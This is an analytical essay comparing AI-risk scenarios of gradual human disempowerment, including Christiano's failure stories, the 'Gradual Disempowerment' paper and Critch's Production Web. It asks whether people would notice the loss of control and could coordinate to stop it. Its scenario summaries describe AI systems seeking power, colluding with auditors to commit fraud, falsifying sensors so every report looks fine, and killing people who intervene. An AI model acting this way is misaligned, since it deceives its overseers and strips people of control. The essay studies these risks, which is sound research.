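Shah agreed with much of Clarke's analysis but thought that dependence on AI systems and opposition from them were the main reasons to expect lock-in. Another critic argued that none of the five mechanisms would permanently lock in badly aligned AI unless the AI itself sought power. This critic saw no obvious reason for the problems of incentives and ambiguity to grow much worse over hundreds of years, and considered regulatory capture mainly a problem of bad developers. The critic accepted that dependence might make AI permanent but argued that people could still improve it, as YouTube did when it changed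 a recommendation system built to maximise clicks.

Christiano largely accepted the conclusion. In a later clarification quoted under *What failure looks like*, he said that misaligned power-seeking is "the main way the problem is locked in". Part I is therefore less separate from Part II than it first appears. Confusion and competition can explain why people let the problem grow, but he relies mainly on power-seeking AI systems to explain why people can never fix it.

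### Applying the two questions

If everyone in Part I understood the decline early, and this was common knowledge, the public's campaigns would have the right target and elites would have less to argue about. But a state that slowed down alone would still fall behind. Ngo may be right that governments could do a great deal at home even so, since they already regulate dangerous industries in a competitive world. Going by what Christiano wrote, though, information alone would not be enough.

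If states could make an enforceable agreement but their beliefs stayed the same, they would have little reason to sign one that required sacrifices, because their elites would still be unsure whether anything was wrong and their people would be getting richer. If they did sign, they might limit whatever they could easily measure, and AI systems could get around those limits as they got around the earlier proxies.

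Part I therefore assumes both failures, as in the delegation model's case where the true harm is 2 and the actors believe it is 1. **People notice that something is wrong but don't understand it well enough, and competition punishes those who act anyway.** The failure to understand seems to matter more, since Christiano returns to it repeatedly and only once mentions states that brake. Even having both knowledge and an agreement might only buy time. Christiano told Shulman that he didn't want unity and stability to seem like "a solution rather than a stopgap", and people would still need to solve alignment while the agreement held. Late in Part I, neither knowledge nor an agreement would work, because the AI systems would oppose any large attempt at repair.

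In Part II, people already know about the danger in general terms. If they also knew how large it was and when it would become irreversible, they might well act in time. Christiano expects them to wait for a clear warning, which suggests that clear evidence could persuade them to act. He doesn't mention rivals who would take advantage of a country that adopted safety measures on its own. But he writes that the world of Part II still has the problems of Part I, so a company or state that reduced its dependence on AI might lose a lot by doing so. Information could be enough if the danger were so great that each actor would protect itself whatever the others did. Otherwise, they would also need an agreement.

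An agreement without better information would probably achieve less. Governments that didn't know the size of the danger might agree to something easy, such as sharing reports of AI failures, but they would hesitate to give up systems that were working well. **Part II is therefore closer to unnoticed drift, although what people fail to notice is the size of the danger and the point of no return.** They are much like the groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments that didn't know where the threshold was. Some of them do become certain when a cascade of failures begins or the army stops following orders, but by then they can't do anything about it.

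## What does the 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment" assume?

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, people lose their influence because institutions no longer need them. Kulveit and colleagues try to avoid relying on power-seeking AI systems, which are Christiano's main explanation for why people can never win back the influence they lose.

The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states now serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
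2. Two things keep them in line. One is deliberate action, such as voting or choosing what to buy. The other is implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need human labour, taxes and cooperation.
3. As AI replaces human work and thought, both of these become weaker.
4. Some institutions already reward things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
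5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one makes failures in the others worse.
6. If they all fail together, people will be unable to command resources or influence what happens, and may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

Most of the argument rests on implicit alignment. A government that wants to mistreat its citizens still needs them to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, which limits how badly it can treat them. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and co-author of the paper, told Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2025 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He argued that democracy spread through competition, because countries with educated and politically powerful citizens became richer and stronger in war.

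If he is right, people have long relied on a protection that nobody designed. "Gradual Disempowerment" says they may struggle to recognise its importance because they have never seen a world without it. Voters know they have a vote, but they are less likely to think of their taxes as a source of political power, and no statistical office publishes a figure for how much the government needs them. This is probably the best reason in the paper to expect people to lose power without noticing.

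History offers partial examples of such a world. Some governments are funded by oil revenue and need little tax from their citizens, and "Gradual Disempowerment" draws on these cases. But even an oil state needs people to guard the wells and run the ministries, so it can't show what would happen if AI did those jobs too.

### Would people notice and coordinate?

"Gradual Disempowerment" answers "Not necessarily" to this question and argues that the transition would be hard to resist because pressure on one system spreads to the others. If people try to use the state and public opinion to protect their economic power, companies that profit from replacing workers have a reason to win over both. These companies use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion, and the new policies make them richer still, so they can spend more on influence.

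The people in this example have noticed that they are losing economic power and have chosen a sensible response, but they fail because their opponents can weaken the institutions they were counting on. "Gradual Disempowerment" answers the question of whether people can coordinate to stop the loss, but barely addresses whether they would notice it.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues kept this answer in *Position*, the revised version they published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, with a new title and a slightly different abstract. Its lay summary repeats the question, the "Not necessarily" and the explanation about pressure spreading between systems.

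That reason doesn't quite match the prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies would have preferred to hold back together. Here some companies like the outcome and lobby for it. They resemble the unequal actors in the delegation model, who would turn down an enforceable agreement even though they understood everything. But "Gradual Disempowerment" also describes ordinary competitive pressure. According to the lay summary, decision-makers who resist the pressure to replace people will eventually lose out to those who don't.

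### Shifted burdens

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that if one system stops serving people, the system often suggested to make up for it is under the same kind of pressure. For example, if AI takes most jobs, the state could tax the profits and pay everyone an income, but this would shift the burden of protecting people onto the state, which is also under pressure to stop serving them.

AI could make households far more dependent on the government without lowering their income, while the government comes to need them much less. Suppose a household lives on 100 a month, 90 from wages and 10 from benefits. If the government halves benefits, the household loses 5. Then AI takes over most work, the household's wages fall to 10, and a generous government raises its benefits to 90. The household still has 100 a month, but it would now lose 45 if the government halved benefits. Meanwhile, the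 government has started to get most of its revenue from AI companies, so it would lose little without the household's taxes.

Relying on democratic habits and public opinion to keep the government honest shifts the burden again, this time to culture, when AI produces much of what people read and watch. According to the lay summary of *Position*, AI could also give states "unprecedented influence over human culture and behavior", which would make it harder for people to organise. Protecting culture through regulation or consumer choices would put the burden back on the state or the economy.

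One system might still be able to rescue another. For example, people could strengthen the state before they came to depend on it so heavily. The argument is strongest if all three systems weaken at about the same time, which "Gradual Disempowerment" predicts because all three serve people for the same reason. But the paper doesn't estimate how quickly each would weaken. If governments stayed responsive for twenty years after employers stopped needing human workers, voters could use that time to secure legal protections.

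### The economy

"Gradual Disempowerment" predicts that companies that insist on human oversight will lose business to companies that let AI decide, because AI will eventually make better and faster decisions about investment, supply and prices. Duvenaud adds that investors will stop funding "human capital", such as universities, once automation gives them a better return. This process doesn't require anyone to be mistaken, since a manager who replaces the last human buyer in her department may understand what she is contributing to.

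However, the economy may grow quickly throughout the transition, so the usual statistics would look excellent and could hide part of what is happening. Duvenaud told Wiblin that the short run would probably look really good for the average person, as nearly all goods and services became cheaper and many services improved. He thinks people might then spend a long time enjoying something like luxury apartments while the machine economy grew around them. In his account, the frightening part comes later, when a basic resource such as land or power becomes scarce and people have to compete with machines for it. In this pattern of late recognition, people who first saw the danger at that stage would have little left to bargain with.

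Losing a job is hard to overlook, and Duvenaud expects people to worry about it a great deal. But economic growth can hide the loss of bargaining power. People might know that machines do almost all the work and still believe they have retired on generous terms.

Wiblin asked why owning all the AI systems wouldn't protect people, since the profits would make them richer and in a sense more powerful than ever. Duvenaud thought it was a good idea to try to set up such protections, and he conceded that people might keep a small share of the income forever. But he worried that the owners would neither produce anything nor make the decisions in an economy perhaps thousands of times larger than today's, and that others might stop respecting their property rights.

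Duvenaud compared them to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections, mostly knew the entrepreneurs and could see what was happening. They still missed out on most of the new wealth, and as far as he understands, they ended up slightly poorer while the country became much richer.

Duvenaud's sketch of the aristocrats seems to describe people who noticed the change and lost anyway, but it doesn't show that they understood the change or tried to stop it. An aristocrat could watch a mill being built without realising that land would stop being the main source of wealth. The aristocrats also lost ground to other people, in a society that still needed human workers, so the comparison is little help in judging how far a whole species could fall.

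### Culture

Competition explains less here. Until recently, ideas could spread only through human minds, so a set of ideas that ruined everyone who held it would tend to die out. AI systems can now produce ideas and pass them to one another, and Duvenaud expects this exchange to eventually bypass human influence.

The paper also argues that people lack learned defences against a culture that AI helps to create. People have had centuries to learn to distrust flatterers and salesmen, but only a few years to develop similar habits towards an AI companion that is always patient and remembers everything they tell it.

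People's preferences may also change. Suppose a man thinks an AI friend is a poor substitute for a human one, but after five years with an AI friend he finds people tiresome. He knows his friend is a machine, and no competitor is forcing him to keep it. He sees the change in himself and approves of it, so he doesn't fit well into either a scenario where people fail to notice the drift or one where they notice but competition keeps them from stopping it. Whether he has lost anything depends partly on whether one judges by his old preferences or his new ones.

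In an extreme version of this, Duvenaud imagines that a future government might regard a small group of people living on an acre of land as "criminally decadent", because the same resources could support millions of virtual beings that seemed more deserving. If people came to agree, they might give up their remaining influence on moral grounds. Better information would not necessarily stop them, and a treaty would not help because they would no longer want one.

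### States

States also face competitive pressure. A government that keeps people in charge of its administration and army may fall behind rivals that automate both. As a government automates, it also loses its reasons to listen to its citizens. According to the lay summary of *Position*, states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure their citizens were represented.

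Elections and parliaments could continue throughout, which would make the change harder to see. Duvenaud expects politicians to gradually become channels for advice from systems like ChatGPT. He doesn't think this is necessarily bad at first, because politicians who use AI will be more effective and voters may feel better represented.

But he also describes voters who know what is happening and object to it. In his account, every politician talks about jobs, and some promise to keep people in charge. Once in office, they have no workable way to slow automation, because competition constrains whichever party wins. The voters are frustrated every time, and at the next election they look for someone who will follow through.

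Their objections may even speed up the loss. Duvenaud argues that states can tolerate civil disobedience today because most people have jobs to go to. If 30 or 40 percent of the population had unlimited time to protest, and could do so as effectively as now, he thinks the state would collapse. Governments would therefore restrict political freedom, and they would have less reason to hold back once they no longer needed people to move around freely for work. Citizens might also turn on one another. If everyone lives on a fixed pool of public money, each group's gain is another group's loss. (He concedes that people might persuade the government to enlarge the pool.)

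Today's pensions are weak evidence that governments in this scenario would keep supporting people who do no paid work. Pensioners can vote, and the state still needs the work of their children and neighbours, whereas in the scenario hardly anyone has working relatives. However, a government that wants to suppress a large part of its population needs police and soldiers. As long as those are human, they can refuse, so the government still depends on people. Duvenaud's account of repression is therefore much more plausible if states automate their security forces early.

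The table collects the reasons on each side.

| System | Why people might not notice | Why people who notice might not stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Output and living standards can keep rising | Companies that keep human oversight lose business |
| Culture | People lack learned defences, and their preferences change | States and companies can use AI to shape opinion |
| States | Elections and parliaments continue | Rival states automate, which constrains every government |
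| All three | Nobody has seen a world without implicit alignment | Pressure spreads to the systems that people would use to resist |

### What the remedies imply

"Gradual Disempowerment" puts measurement first among its remedies. It calls for ways to track human influence in each system, for example by treating AI's share of the economy as a separate category from labour and capital. This emphasis fits either assumption. Measurement would help people who might otherwise miss the decline, but rivals who already fear it may also need an agreed measure before they can negotiate limits.

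"Gradual Disempowerment" also discusses limits that governments could place on AI, such as requiring human oversight of important decisions, restricting what AI systems may own or decide, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. The paper describes these limits as stopgaps that depend on international coordination, since a country that adopted them alone would be at a disadvantage. This discussion clearly concerns people who know about the danger and can't escape it alone.

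Other proposals would make people more capable through faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI delegates that argue for a person's interests, and a requirement that people be able to understand what AI systems produce. "Gradual Disempowerment" also calls for research into how to keep a whole civilisation aligned with human interests, which is a different problem from aligning a single AI system. It acknowledges that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

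Duvenaud told Wiblin that his co-author Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, is working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. The index is hard to design because its designers have to decide what it means for a group of people to want something, and then estimate what would have happened if the group had wanted something else. Even the employment rate may be the wrong thing to measure, because people could lose their jobs and keep their influence, or the reverse.

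Duvenaud and a few colleagues are working on forecasting. They are trying to train a language model only on text written before a date such as 1930, then test how well it predicts newspaper headlines from 1940. If a method works on the past, they can use it with a current model to forecast what a particular policy might lead to. This could help people recognise a problem earlier, though they might still not act on it.

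### Experts who expect another system to cope

In an essay that followed the paper, Kulveit described one pattern in how intelligent, well-informed people respond to the argument, which he called a "shell game". When he explained that people could lose their economic power, they said the state would redistribute the wealth. When he explained why the state might stop caring, they said democratic institutions and cultural values would prevent it. When he turned to culture, they suggested an economic or political solution.

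Each reply sounds reasonable on its own, and Kulveit met this pattern most often among specialists in a single system. An economist may understand labour markets well but have only a vague idea of why governments listen to voters. If all specialists assume that the systems outside their field will hold, they can collectively overlook a danger that every one of them has heard about.

Kulveit called another reaction a "flinch", in which a listener would follow the argument about the economy, then change the subject to a detail, such as whether machines will ever outcompete human masseurs, or to a more familiar kind of AI risk. Others wanted to leave the problem to future AI systems that are aligned with people. Kulveit answered that powerful companies or governments will probably build those systems, and that weaker AI will by then have changed what these institutions want.

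He suspects that incentives are partly to blame. AI companies give their researchers little reason to examine a problem that might remain even if their products work as intended, and careers and funding in AI safety have developed around other risks. If he is right, competition can make people less likely to notice the problem, because a company that took it seriously might have to question its own plans while its rivals carried on.

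Kulveit presents all this as his subjective impression, and there are simpler explanations. Many people may have heard a short summary and found it unconvincing. Others may recognize the danger but prefer to work on technical alignment, where they know what to do next and think they can be useful. Still, his examples suggest that people can know each part of the argument without connecting them.

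### Disempowerment spirals

In *Disempowerment spirals* (April 2025), Raymond Douglas, who was second author on "Gradual Disempowerment", and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt address why people don't simply stop something once it gets bad enough. They argue that some threats weaken the ability to respond to them, which lets the threats grow and weaken it further. Their main example is a city that falls under the control of organised crime. The criminals intimidate witnesses, corrupt the police and frighten their opponents into silence, and each success makes the next one easier.

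The authors divide the ability to respond into three parts:

- *Reasoning capacity* is the ability to notice a problem and work out what to do. A group that infiltrates an intelligence service can damage it by tampering with information.
- *Coordination capacity* is the ability to work together. Political polarisation damages it by destroying trust, even when many individuals recognise the problem.
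- *Implementation capacity* is the ability to carry out a decision. A country loses it if an enemy destroys the factories it needs.

Failing to notice gradual disempowerment is a failure of reasoning capacity, while noticing it but being unable to stop competing is mostly a failure of coordination capacity. A society that no longer has the skills to manage without AI, as in Clarke's dependency mechanism, has lost implementation capacity. One threat can damage all three. An AI-run media system might confuse people about what is happening and also make them trust one another less, so the two assumptions can both be true.

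Douglas and Cotton-Barratt also argue that a spiral usually passes its point of no return well before the victim is at its weakest. A cult member may become too isolated to leave while she still has money and friends. Similarly, people could lose the ability to stop their influence from declining while they still have considerable influence left, and they might not know this until they tried to take back some important function and failed. Douglas and Cotton-Barratt therefore want more effort to go into noticing and containing problems early, and less into analysing the final stage.

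They admit they don't have a tight argument that most existential risks work this way. The examples show that such spirals exist, but not how common they are. Many cities have reduced organised crime after years of corruption, and people do leave cults.

Duvenaud thinks people will most likely get partway into gradual disempowerment and then lose control suddenly, through an alignment failure or some other fast takeover. Kulveit likewise thinks the gradual process makes coups more likely. If they are right, the damage to people's ability to respond would matter long before the economy stopped needing them altogether.

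### Would knowledge or an agreement be enough?

If everyone understood the argument early and knew that everyone else did too, a single country could achieve a lot. Its parliament could require human oversight at every bank, so that no bank would lose customers to a less careful domestic rival. Companies would lobby against the law, but they wouldn't yet have the wealth that makes them hard to resist later. People might also be more careful about AI companions while they still had their old preferences. However, foreign competition would remain, and the paper gives no reason to think that knowledge alone would overcome it. Most countries would probably slow the process without stopping it.

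Now suppose states could make an enforceable agreement but understood no more than before. They might well limit autonomous weapons, because that danger is easy to see. They would have much less reason to restrict AI accountants, advisers and friends while the economy was growing and elections were held on schedule. The agreement would therefore leave out many of the kinds of delegation that the paper is about.

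To stop disempowerment in the economy and the state, people seem to need both knowledge and an agreement, as they do in Part I of Christiano's story. In that story, knowledge is harder to obtain than agreement, because AI systems increasingly control what people can find out. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that people could understand now, and expect it to continue even where people resist. **"Gradual Disempowerment" mainly assumes that people notice the competition but cannot stop it, although earlier changes go unnoticed during the period when an agreement would be easiest to reach.** Culture is the exception, because people may notice the change and remain free to refuse it, but come to like it.

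## What do related scenarios assume?

Other writers have also described humanity losing control through a long series of ordinary business and military decisions. Their stories resemble the two central texts but differ in who becomes worried, how early, and what hinders anyone who tries to stop.

### The Production Web

Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, imagines software that recommends more profitable decisions to managers. ("Multipolar" means having many powerful actors, with none in charge.) The managers find that the software can run their staff directly, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in construction, property, materials and utilities begin to trade with one another, negotiating faster than people can. Eventually they can supply each other with everything they need. Critch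 calls this network the Production Web.

At this stage hardly anyone is worse off. Workers who lose their jobs get generous retirement packages, and the companies sell a huge range of goods at very low prices. But the companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies. Regulators want to know how the companies produce so much so cheaply, but they no longer have a paper trail, and their audits reveal little. Board members are also worried because they can't tell whether their own companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it.

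Anyone who took the companies to court would struggle to show harm. Antitrust policy in the story follows the consumer welfare standard, which is based on how companies affect consumers, and consumers are doing very well.

Eventually people realise "with collective certainty" that the companies' goals conflict with human survival. By then everyone depends on the companies' facilities, which are too well defended to shut down. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can no longer survive.

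This is a clear case of late recognition, but people with formal power over the companies worry long before anyone is certain. A board that can't tell whether its company is doing harm will find it hard to justify closing a very profitable business, and in this version no board tries to close one.

### Why one careful company changes little

Critch wrote several versions of the story. In version 1b, engineers automate their jobs before managers do, and the ending is the same. He calls this kind of process "robust" because it continues even if someone drops out, and "agent-agnostic" because it doesn't matter who carries out each step.

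His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. Anyone can lead, and a walker who wanders off will hurry to catch up. If you want to keep one person away from the restaurant, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to hold that person back.

In the Production Web, a company whose board insisted on reviewing every large deal would lose business to its competitors, so a single alert board can do little. Critch therefore wants to weaken this competitive pressure as well as build AI systems that care about keeping people in control. He also mentions research showing that competition has sometimes raised safety standards.

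The restaurant example makes a change of plan look easier than it would be for companies. The walkers can talk it over in a minute and probably all want a decent dinner, while rival companies want each other's customers.

### Foreign rivals and free houses

In version 1c, the banks automate too, and regulators demand detailed reports on the companies' spending and how it will benefit society. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. Some people ask their governments to shut down the Production Web, but the governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them for survival.

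Critch presents version 1c as another route to the same ending as version 1a, but the difference matters a great deal for prevention. In version 1a, foreign rivals play no part, and regulators fail mainly because they can't see what the companies are doing. A government that understood the danger early could have made the companies keep readable accounts and changed the legal standard. In version 1c, governments know more, but a strict country still loses business to a lax one. An enforceable agreement on minimum rules might have helped them. Once people depend on the companies for food, neither information nor an agreement would be enough.

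Version 1d takes little more than a year. Automated organisations that trade in a new digital currency make deals with almost every major company. Most people don't notice how much of the economy these organisations influence, though well-connected executives and some government agencies do. The organisations run anonymous news sites that portray them favourably. They build free houses and give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation. Some officials are alarmed, but governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic because the change seems good for people.

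Version 1d depends more than the others on the public missing the danger, and it is also the least gradual. The people who can see what is happening never make it common knowledge. Even if they had, a few months would have been very little time to negotiate a treaty.

### Agreeing when to slow down

Critch and Russell (2023) retell the story in *TASRA*, which classifies large-scale AI risks. They file it under "diffusion of responsibility", meaning harm for which no single group is accountable. Their real-world example is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from many companies together wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. In that case, people were able to reverse the damage.

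They also tell a smaller story in which employers use an algorithm to predict whether job applicants will be arrested. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, some of them steal to get by, and the resulting arrests seem to confirm the predictions. Courts and regulators notice the problem and try to ban the algorithm, but they fail because it uses information that anyone can find or buy.

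In the new version of the Production Web, people have trouble perceiving the turning point, and the change is so gradual that it is difficult to get them to act together. The ending is less final than in the 2021 version, because people may still be able to shut the companies down by force and regain their influence. They would then face decades of hardship and possibly famine. If the shutdown fails, they may end up at war with the companies or die before they can organise a defence.

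In their summary of the causes, Critch and Russell list competitive pressure and people's failure to agree on when, and by how much, to slow down. They omit the difficulty of perceiving the change, so anyone who read only this summary would classify the story as one about competition that people notice but cannot stop. But people who can't see the turning point will also find it hard to agree on when to slow down. They could all accept that they must stop before continuing becomes dangerous and still disagree about whether that moment is one year away or twenty. The players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments had a similar difficulty when they didn't know where the threshold lay.

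Critch and Russell suggest food regulation as a model. Nobody can taste traces of lead in a meal, but over years the lead can damage the mental health of a whole population. Diners don't have to notice, because the US Food and Drug Administration requires testing and makes shops keep legible records. If the comparison holds, one competent regulator could protect people who never see the danger, as long as it has power over every seller. That might work against version 1a, but in version 1c the sellers can move to another country.

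### People who are frightened early

A week after Critch posted the Production Web, Paul Christiano posted *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which he had written some months before. In this story, society handles AI more competently than he expects, but alignment is harder and the outcome is worse than he expects.

AI systems run factories, choose investments and design weapons. People can no longer judge the designs, so they judge the results. The early failures are easy to recognise. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. People respond sensibly by auditing the auditors, installing more cameras, and penalising AI systems for fraud discovered later.

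Many people are already frightened by this point. Christiano compares their situation to riding a train that is going too fast to jump off and is still accelerating. They understand enough to shut everything down, or at least to leave the new factories idle while experts work out what is going on. But a country that did this alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its own AI systems can produce good forecasts showing this. People are also getting beautiful new homes, and it isn't clear what the harm is.

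This comes close to a prisoner's dilemma between well-informed players, though they do cooperate on some things. When drones that nobody can trace to an owner start to steal, kidnap and extort, governments introduce rules that make someone answerable for each attack. States also sign treaties against the worst abuses. People can tell that the treaties work to some extent, because nobody is dying, but they don't understand how. They also strongly prefer safety measures that don't make their country less competitive. So they can agree to prevent visible attacks, but they keep relying on systems they can't check.

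For a while, AI watchdogs explain real dangers and people act on the warnings. Later, people can't tell true warnings from false ones. Some AI auditors always report that everything is fine. Others, trained to be sceptical, always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way anyone understands. People become numb to both. Finally, the AI systems take over the sensors and the data, so that every report looks perfect, and they stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

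In Christiano's scenario, people's reasonable fear gives way to numbness and they lose the ability to recognise the danger, whereas people in the Production Web go from doubt to certainty. The experts in Christiano's scenario aren't surprised by the ending. He writes that there was no sudden event they could have avoided "if only we'd known".

In the story, better information alone would probably not have let people stop, since the most frightened already knew why they couldn't. An enforceable agreement between the United States and China could have made a pause possible. Whether a pause would have saved them depends on what experts could have learned from the idle factories. Christiano thinks the story would be much less frightening if AI progressed more slowly, mostly because people would have more time to solve the problems. He guesses that the period between a "kind-of-weird" world and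 the final explosion of progress would last 3 to 30 years, and the story assumes about 3.

He also doubts that a real society would be so competent and united. He thinks things might well become a complete mess much earlier, with AI systems committing fraud everywhere while people shout at one another. In that case people would almost certainly notice the trouble, but they might not be able to fix it.

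### Would honest AI advisers be enough?

The two stories led to a long argument on the forum where they appeared. Critch thought the Production Web showed a failure of coordination, while Christiano thought it showed mainly that the companies' AI systems were misaligned with their owners. This dispute affects whether people would notice the danger, because an AI system that really served its owners would presumably warn them.

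Christiano asked why shareholders end up so badly off if their AI systems work for them. He argued that an aligned AI chief executive would explain the danger to the board. Critch answered that the board would already have told it to hold fewer meetings because they slowed the company down. Each board would wish the other boards kept meeting, but none could arrange it. Christiano replied that a system which keeps its board happy while drifting from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment.

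Another commenter suggested that their disagreement might depend on how hard these meetings would be. If a few people could check the AI's work in a couple of days, but companies that skipped the check would outcompete those that did it, the boards would know what they were giving up, and competition would be the problem. If checking took more and more effort as AI became more capable, the boards might hold every meeting and still miss what was going wrong.

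Christiano also thought that competition was too weak to produce Critch's ending. In his example, everyone else saves 99 percent of their income, while one person spends a little more on human needs and saves 95 percent. He estimated that this person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the saving rate, the person's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900. Their share then falls by only about a third, which slightly strengthens his point.

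Critch agreed that supporting people would cost very little in the long run. But the calculation leaves out the competitive disadvantage of keeping them in charge. A company could easily afford its shareholders' living expenses and still lose a deal because it had to wait for their approval.

Carl Shulman, who had also questioned Christiano's first story, made what is probably the best objection to the Production Web. He argued that a few powerful states control much of the world economy. They regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided nuclear war with one another. Honest AI advisers would tell these states' leaders that they were going to die along with everyone else. Shulman thought there were few enough of these states to reach a bargain. He accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous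 risks even with aligned advisers, but thought it unlikely.

Critch replied with an example of two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one of them, a faction forms that cares more about efficiency. The shift is too subtle for the leaders of either culture to call a meeting about it. The faction makes its culture more productive, and by the time this threatens the other culture, the faction is too strong to suppress. The other culture then lets a similar faction grow. Critch put the chance that a race of this kind would end in human extinction this century at 10 percent or more.

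Competition explains why the factions grow, but Critch's answer to Shulman is that the leaders don't notice until it is too late. **The Production Web therefore depends more on leaders failing to notice than Critch's emphasis on competition suggests.** If they noticed in time, he would need another reason why powerful governments don't act to save themselves.

One commenter thought that Critch's and Christiano's stories both required failures of alignment and coordination, and that neither story would be very plausible if people removed or greatly reduced either failure. In the delegation model, this resembles the case in which information and an agreement would each be enough. This view is hopeful, but partial success might not be enough, since the people in Christiano's story fix many faulty AI systems and sign several treaties and still lose.

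### Small, sensible decisions

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a much shorter account of how people might lose control. AI systems begin with emails and office administration, then take over projects, departments and supply chains. Managers who try to keep watch can't follow the pace of business. They don't want to give up their authority, but keeping it would put them at an immediate disadvantage. Armies can't remove their AI systems either, because a force without them would be outmatched.

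In the account by Hendrycks and colleagues, each decision to delegate work to automated systems saves time or money. As in "Gradual Disempowerment", a manager who understood the whole process would still delegate, so this account fits the case where people notice the problem but competition keeps them from stopping it. The combined effect may still be harder to see than any single decision. Hendrycks and colleagues write in their summary that automated systems could gain control "insidiously" as society comes to depend on them.

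They also think that officials in a race to build self-improving AI could tolerate a 10 percent or higher risk of losing control if they believed the alternative was to fall behind a rival. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, which makes a 10 percent risk more than 30,000 times as high. The AI race example concerns a fast loss of control, but officials who would knowingly accept that risk seem unlikely to stop a slower process merely because someone had measured it.

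Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect voluntary pauses to work, and they think a treaty that nobody can verify would be ineffective. They favour deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI. That might work against one large project in a known data centre, but it is hard to see what a state could sabotage to stop thousands of foreign companies from letting AI choose their suppliers. They also advise governments to adopt AI weapons and bring AI carefully into military command. Even if each country is careful, this advice adds to the pressure they describe.

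### When there is no way back

Unlike the other accounts, which are stories or sketches of a particular process, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* analyses what would have to fail. It doesn't assume either that people notice the loss or that they fail to. It defines permanent disempowerment as having no realistic way to regain influence, so whether people are permanently disempowered depends on what they could actually do. A hospital might have the legal right to switch off the AI that runs its wards, but that right would be of little use if no one there could run the wards without it.

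The analysis divides an intervention into four steps: detecting the danger, understanding it, deciding what to do, and acting. When drift goes unnoticed, people fail at one of the first two steps. Competition affects the decision, and dependence on AI makes it harder to act.

Some safeguards work even if nobody detects the danger. For example, a law could require hospitals to run their wards without AI for one week a year. Staff would then keep their skills whether or not anyone believed that human influence was falling. The law would have to cover every hospital, since one that did this alone would have higher costs than its competitors.

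Speed also matters. If companies make important changes to their AI systems every three months and a regulator needs a year to assess a change and respond, the regulator may stay about four changes behind. Oversight may still work if existing safeguards cover the new systems, or if the regulator has the power to keep a change out of use until it has responded.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also explains why plans for surviving a disaster don't cover the whole risk. Let *C* be an AI-related catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, *E* a permanent loss such as extinction or disempowerment, and *Q* the chance of avoiding *E* if *C* happens. Then:

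P(*E*) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(*E* without *C*)

The last term includes gradual disempowerment with no catastrophe along the way. The paper doesn't estimate any of these probabilities, so the following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent and the chance of avoiding permanent loss after one is 90 percent. Catastrophes then contribute 1 percentage point of risk. If there is also a 2 percent chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe, the total is 3 percent, and perfect recovery from catastrophes would remove only a third of it.

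This approach also sets a high standard of proof, because people can have little influence for fifty years without losing it for good. A scenario has to explain why they have no realistic way to regain it. Critch's 2021 versions give a reasonable explanation, which is that the factories are defended and people depend on them. In the 2023 version, a painful shutdown may still work.

### How the scenarios compare

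| Scenario | Who notices, and when | Why people don't stop it | Closest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production Web, versions 1a and 1b | Regulators and boards worry early, but people are certain only when it is too late | They can't trace transactions or prove harm, and later they depend on the companies | Unnoticed drift, then late recognition |
| Production Web, version 1c | Regulators demand reports, and some people call for a shutdown | Lax countries attract business, and a shutdown would mean civil war | Noticed-but-unstoppable competition |
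| Production Web, version 1d | Executives and some agencies notice within months, but most people don't | Events move quickly, and the public is delighted | Unnoticed drift, then late recognition |
| Critch and Russell | People struggle to see the turning point and become certain later | They can't agree on when or how much to slow down | Both |
| Christiano's 2021 story | Many people are frightened early, but warnings later lose their meaning | No country can stop alone, and later nobody can check the AI systems | Noticed-but-unstoppable competition |
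| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Managers see that they can't keep up | Anyone who holds back loses out at once | Noticed-but-unstoppable competition |
| *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* | Left open | Detection, decisions or the means to intervene may fail | Either |

**In the most common pattern, people worry early but become certain only late.** While they are competing, they suspect a problem but aren't sure enough to accept the losses that stopping would bring. Every version of the Production Web follows this pattern, as does Duvenaud's account of people who live well until land or power runs short. Christiano's 2021 story is the main exception.

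That count isn't evidence of how a real decline would go. Critch wrote or co-wrote most of the stories that follow the pattern, and Christiano says a wider community refining such stories shaped his own. Still, none of these authors describes a society where nobody sees anything wrong until the end.

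## Could a loss of human influence go unnoticed?

Unnoticed drift can happen even if some people see that something is wrong. It requires only that too few people recognise, before it is too late to act, how much influence they are losing, why they are losing it and whether they could get it back. Four things could hide this from them: rising prosperity, indicators that look good, preferences that change along with the loss, and dependence on AI for information.

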